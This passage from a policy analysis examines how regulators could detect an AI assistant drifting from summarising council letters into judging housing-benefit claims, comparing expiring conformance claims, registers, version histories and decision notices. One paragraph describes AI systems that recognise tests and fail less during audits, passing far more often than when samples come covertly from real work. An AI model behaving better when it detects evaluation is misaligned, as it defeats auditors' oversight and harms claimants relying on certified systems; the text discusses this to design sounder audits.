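A more radical proposal, from *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), would replace the one-time assessment with a claim that expires. The claim specifies a frozen configuration (the exact model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits), a declared mix of tasks, a maximum failure rate, and a limit on the number of tasks it covers. An identifying code derived from the configuration would reveal any change. The claim lapses if the configuration changes, monitoring raises an alarm, or the task limit runs out. The work then passes to a fallback, such as officials working without the assistant.

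The main formula is a weighted average:

average failure rate = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *q* is each kind of task's share of the system's work, and *p* is how often the system fails at that kind of task. An auditor tests a sample of tasks and certifies the system only if it fails so few that its true average failure rate is very unlikely to be above the limit. With a limit of 5% and a sample of 400 tasks, deVadoss allows at most 11 failures. A system with a true failure rate of 5% would pass no more than 2.5% of audits.

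Suppose the council's assistant fails on 2% of letters and 15% of benefit claims. The council declares that it handles only letters, so its average is 2%. If claims grow to 30% of the work, the average becomes:

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 15% = 5.9%

The council's declaration is now false and its assistant is over the limit, although the software is the same. The declaration has an advantage over Article 3(23) because it includes the task mix, so a change of use makes it false without any argument about what counts as a modification.

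However, a small use has little effect on the average failure rate. If claims are only 1% of the work, the average rises only to 2.13%. deVadoss calculates that an audit of 400 tasks would pass such a system about 85% of the time, even though its failure rate on claims is three times the limit. Certifying claims separately would take 312 claims cases, and an auditor sampling from all the work would need about 31,200 tasks to collect them.

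The audit might still expose the council more simply. If claims are 1% of the work, a random sample of 400 real tasks has about a 98% chance of including at least one. An auditor who read the sample would then see an official asking who deserves housing benefit, whatever the system's failure rate. This works only if the sample comes from actual use. deVadoss favours such samples for a different reason, that AI systems may behave better when they recognise a test. In one calculation, a system that failed 6% of the time in real work, but recognised every test and failed much less often during tests, passed 74% of audits. When the auditor secretly drew the sample from real work, it passed 0.2%.

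Repeated testing gives a poor system many chances to pass. deVadoss simulated 24 successive recertifications with a mixture of good and borderline systems. Applying the same test each time certified at least one borderline system in 23% of the runs. Making the test stricter at each round cut this to about 1% of runs, but the stricter tests certified only about a fifth of the good systems.

All of this evidence is synthetic, and deVadoss did not test a real AI product. The scheme also requires someone other than the deployer, such as a cloud platform or an app store, to see the actual traffic, and independent people to judge whether each sampled answer was a failure. The most serious objection may be that the configuration has to stay frozen. Any change would end the claim, while CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the reassessment rules so that companies keep fixing faults. A council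 whose vendor updates a hosted assistant every few weeks would have to recertify it after every update or turn it off. The proposal seems better suited to narrow tools that make many similar decisions than to an office assistant.

### Registers, version histories and notices

Registering each use, as US federal agencies do, would give the EU database the field it lacks for public authorities. Each entry is quick to write, although an authority with hundreds of small uses would need something like the American exception for common office tasks. But someone who doesn't recognise a new use won't register it, and audits have found large gaps in several countries' registers. Tying registration to a routine event might help. For example, the finance department could refuse to renew a software licence until the office using it had confirmed its list of uses.

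Public version histories would take even less work, because the Commission would only have to keep old entries visible. A claimant appealing against an old decision could then find out what the tool was for at the time. But a history would include only reported changes, and companies that expect people to compare versions may write vaguer descriptions to avoid editing them.

Notice to affected people works differently because it reaches someone with a reason to object. Article 26(11) requires deployers of listed high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people to inform those people that they are subject to the system. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A refusal letter that mentioned an AI recommendation would let a claimant, a lawyer or an advice centre ask what the system was and who had checked it.

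This duty applies only to deployers of high-risk systems, so a council that hasn't recognised that its system is now high-risk will not send the notice. A wider rule could require the notice whenever AI contributes to a decision about an individual, whatever the system's classification. The officer closing a case would then have to record on screen whether an AI assistant had helped to assess it, and the answer would go into the letter. This would check for AI use more often than a yearly review, and it would ask the officer who handled the case, who would know whether the assistant had been used.

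Critics usually say that people ignore notices, particularly if every letter carries the same sentence about "AI tools". Naming the task would make the notices more informative. Officers might also tick "no" out of habit or fear, but a false answer would at least be in the file, where it could help an investigator later.

### The housing-benefit assistant under each proposal

The table applies each proposal to the hardest version of the example, assuming that no manager announces the change. In this version, the vendor has clearly excluded benefit decisions, but staff slip from using the system to summarise letters into using it to judge claims.

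| Proposal | Would it have caught the change? |
|---|---|
| Automatic messages from the vendor | Perhaps, if the vendor's classifier recognised the prompts and a manager read the message |
| Periodic review of updates | No, because the software did not change and had no assessed version |
| Yearly review of uses by the council | Probably, but up to a year late and only if staff were candid |
| Testable purpose | Yes, if the council wrote one and someone compared it with the logs |
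| Assessment that expires | Probably, through a sample of real tasks, but the council would need such an assessment while it was only summarising letters |
| Register of uses | Only if someone recognised the new use |
| Public version history | No, because there was no entry to change |
| Notice under Article 26(11) | Only if the council knew the system had become high-risk |
| Notice whenever AI helps with a decision | Probably, from the first claims onwards, if officers answered honestly |

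The measures most likely to work depend on the council's own records, which hold the evidence of the new use. A short written statement of the system's purpose, a question in the case management system and a yearly check of a random sample of logs would together cost far less than a conformity assessment. They would also keep claimants' details with the council instead of sending them to the vendor for inspection.

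These measures would not catch an officer who uses a personal account and ticks "no", or a council that knows about the new use and chooses not to report it. Finding those cases would take a whistleblower, a successful appeal or an outside audit that compared decisions before and after the change. The first sign might be a sudden rise in refusals, or many decision letters with nearly identical reasoning.
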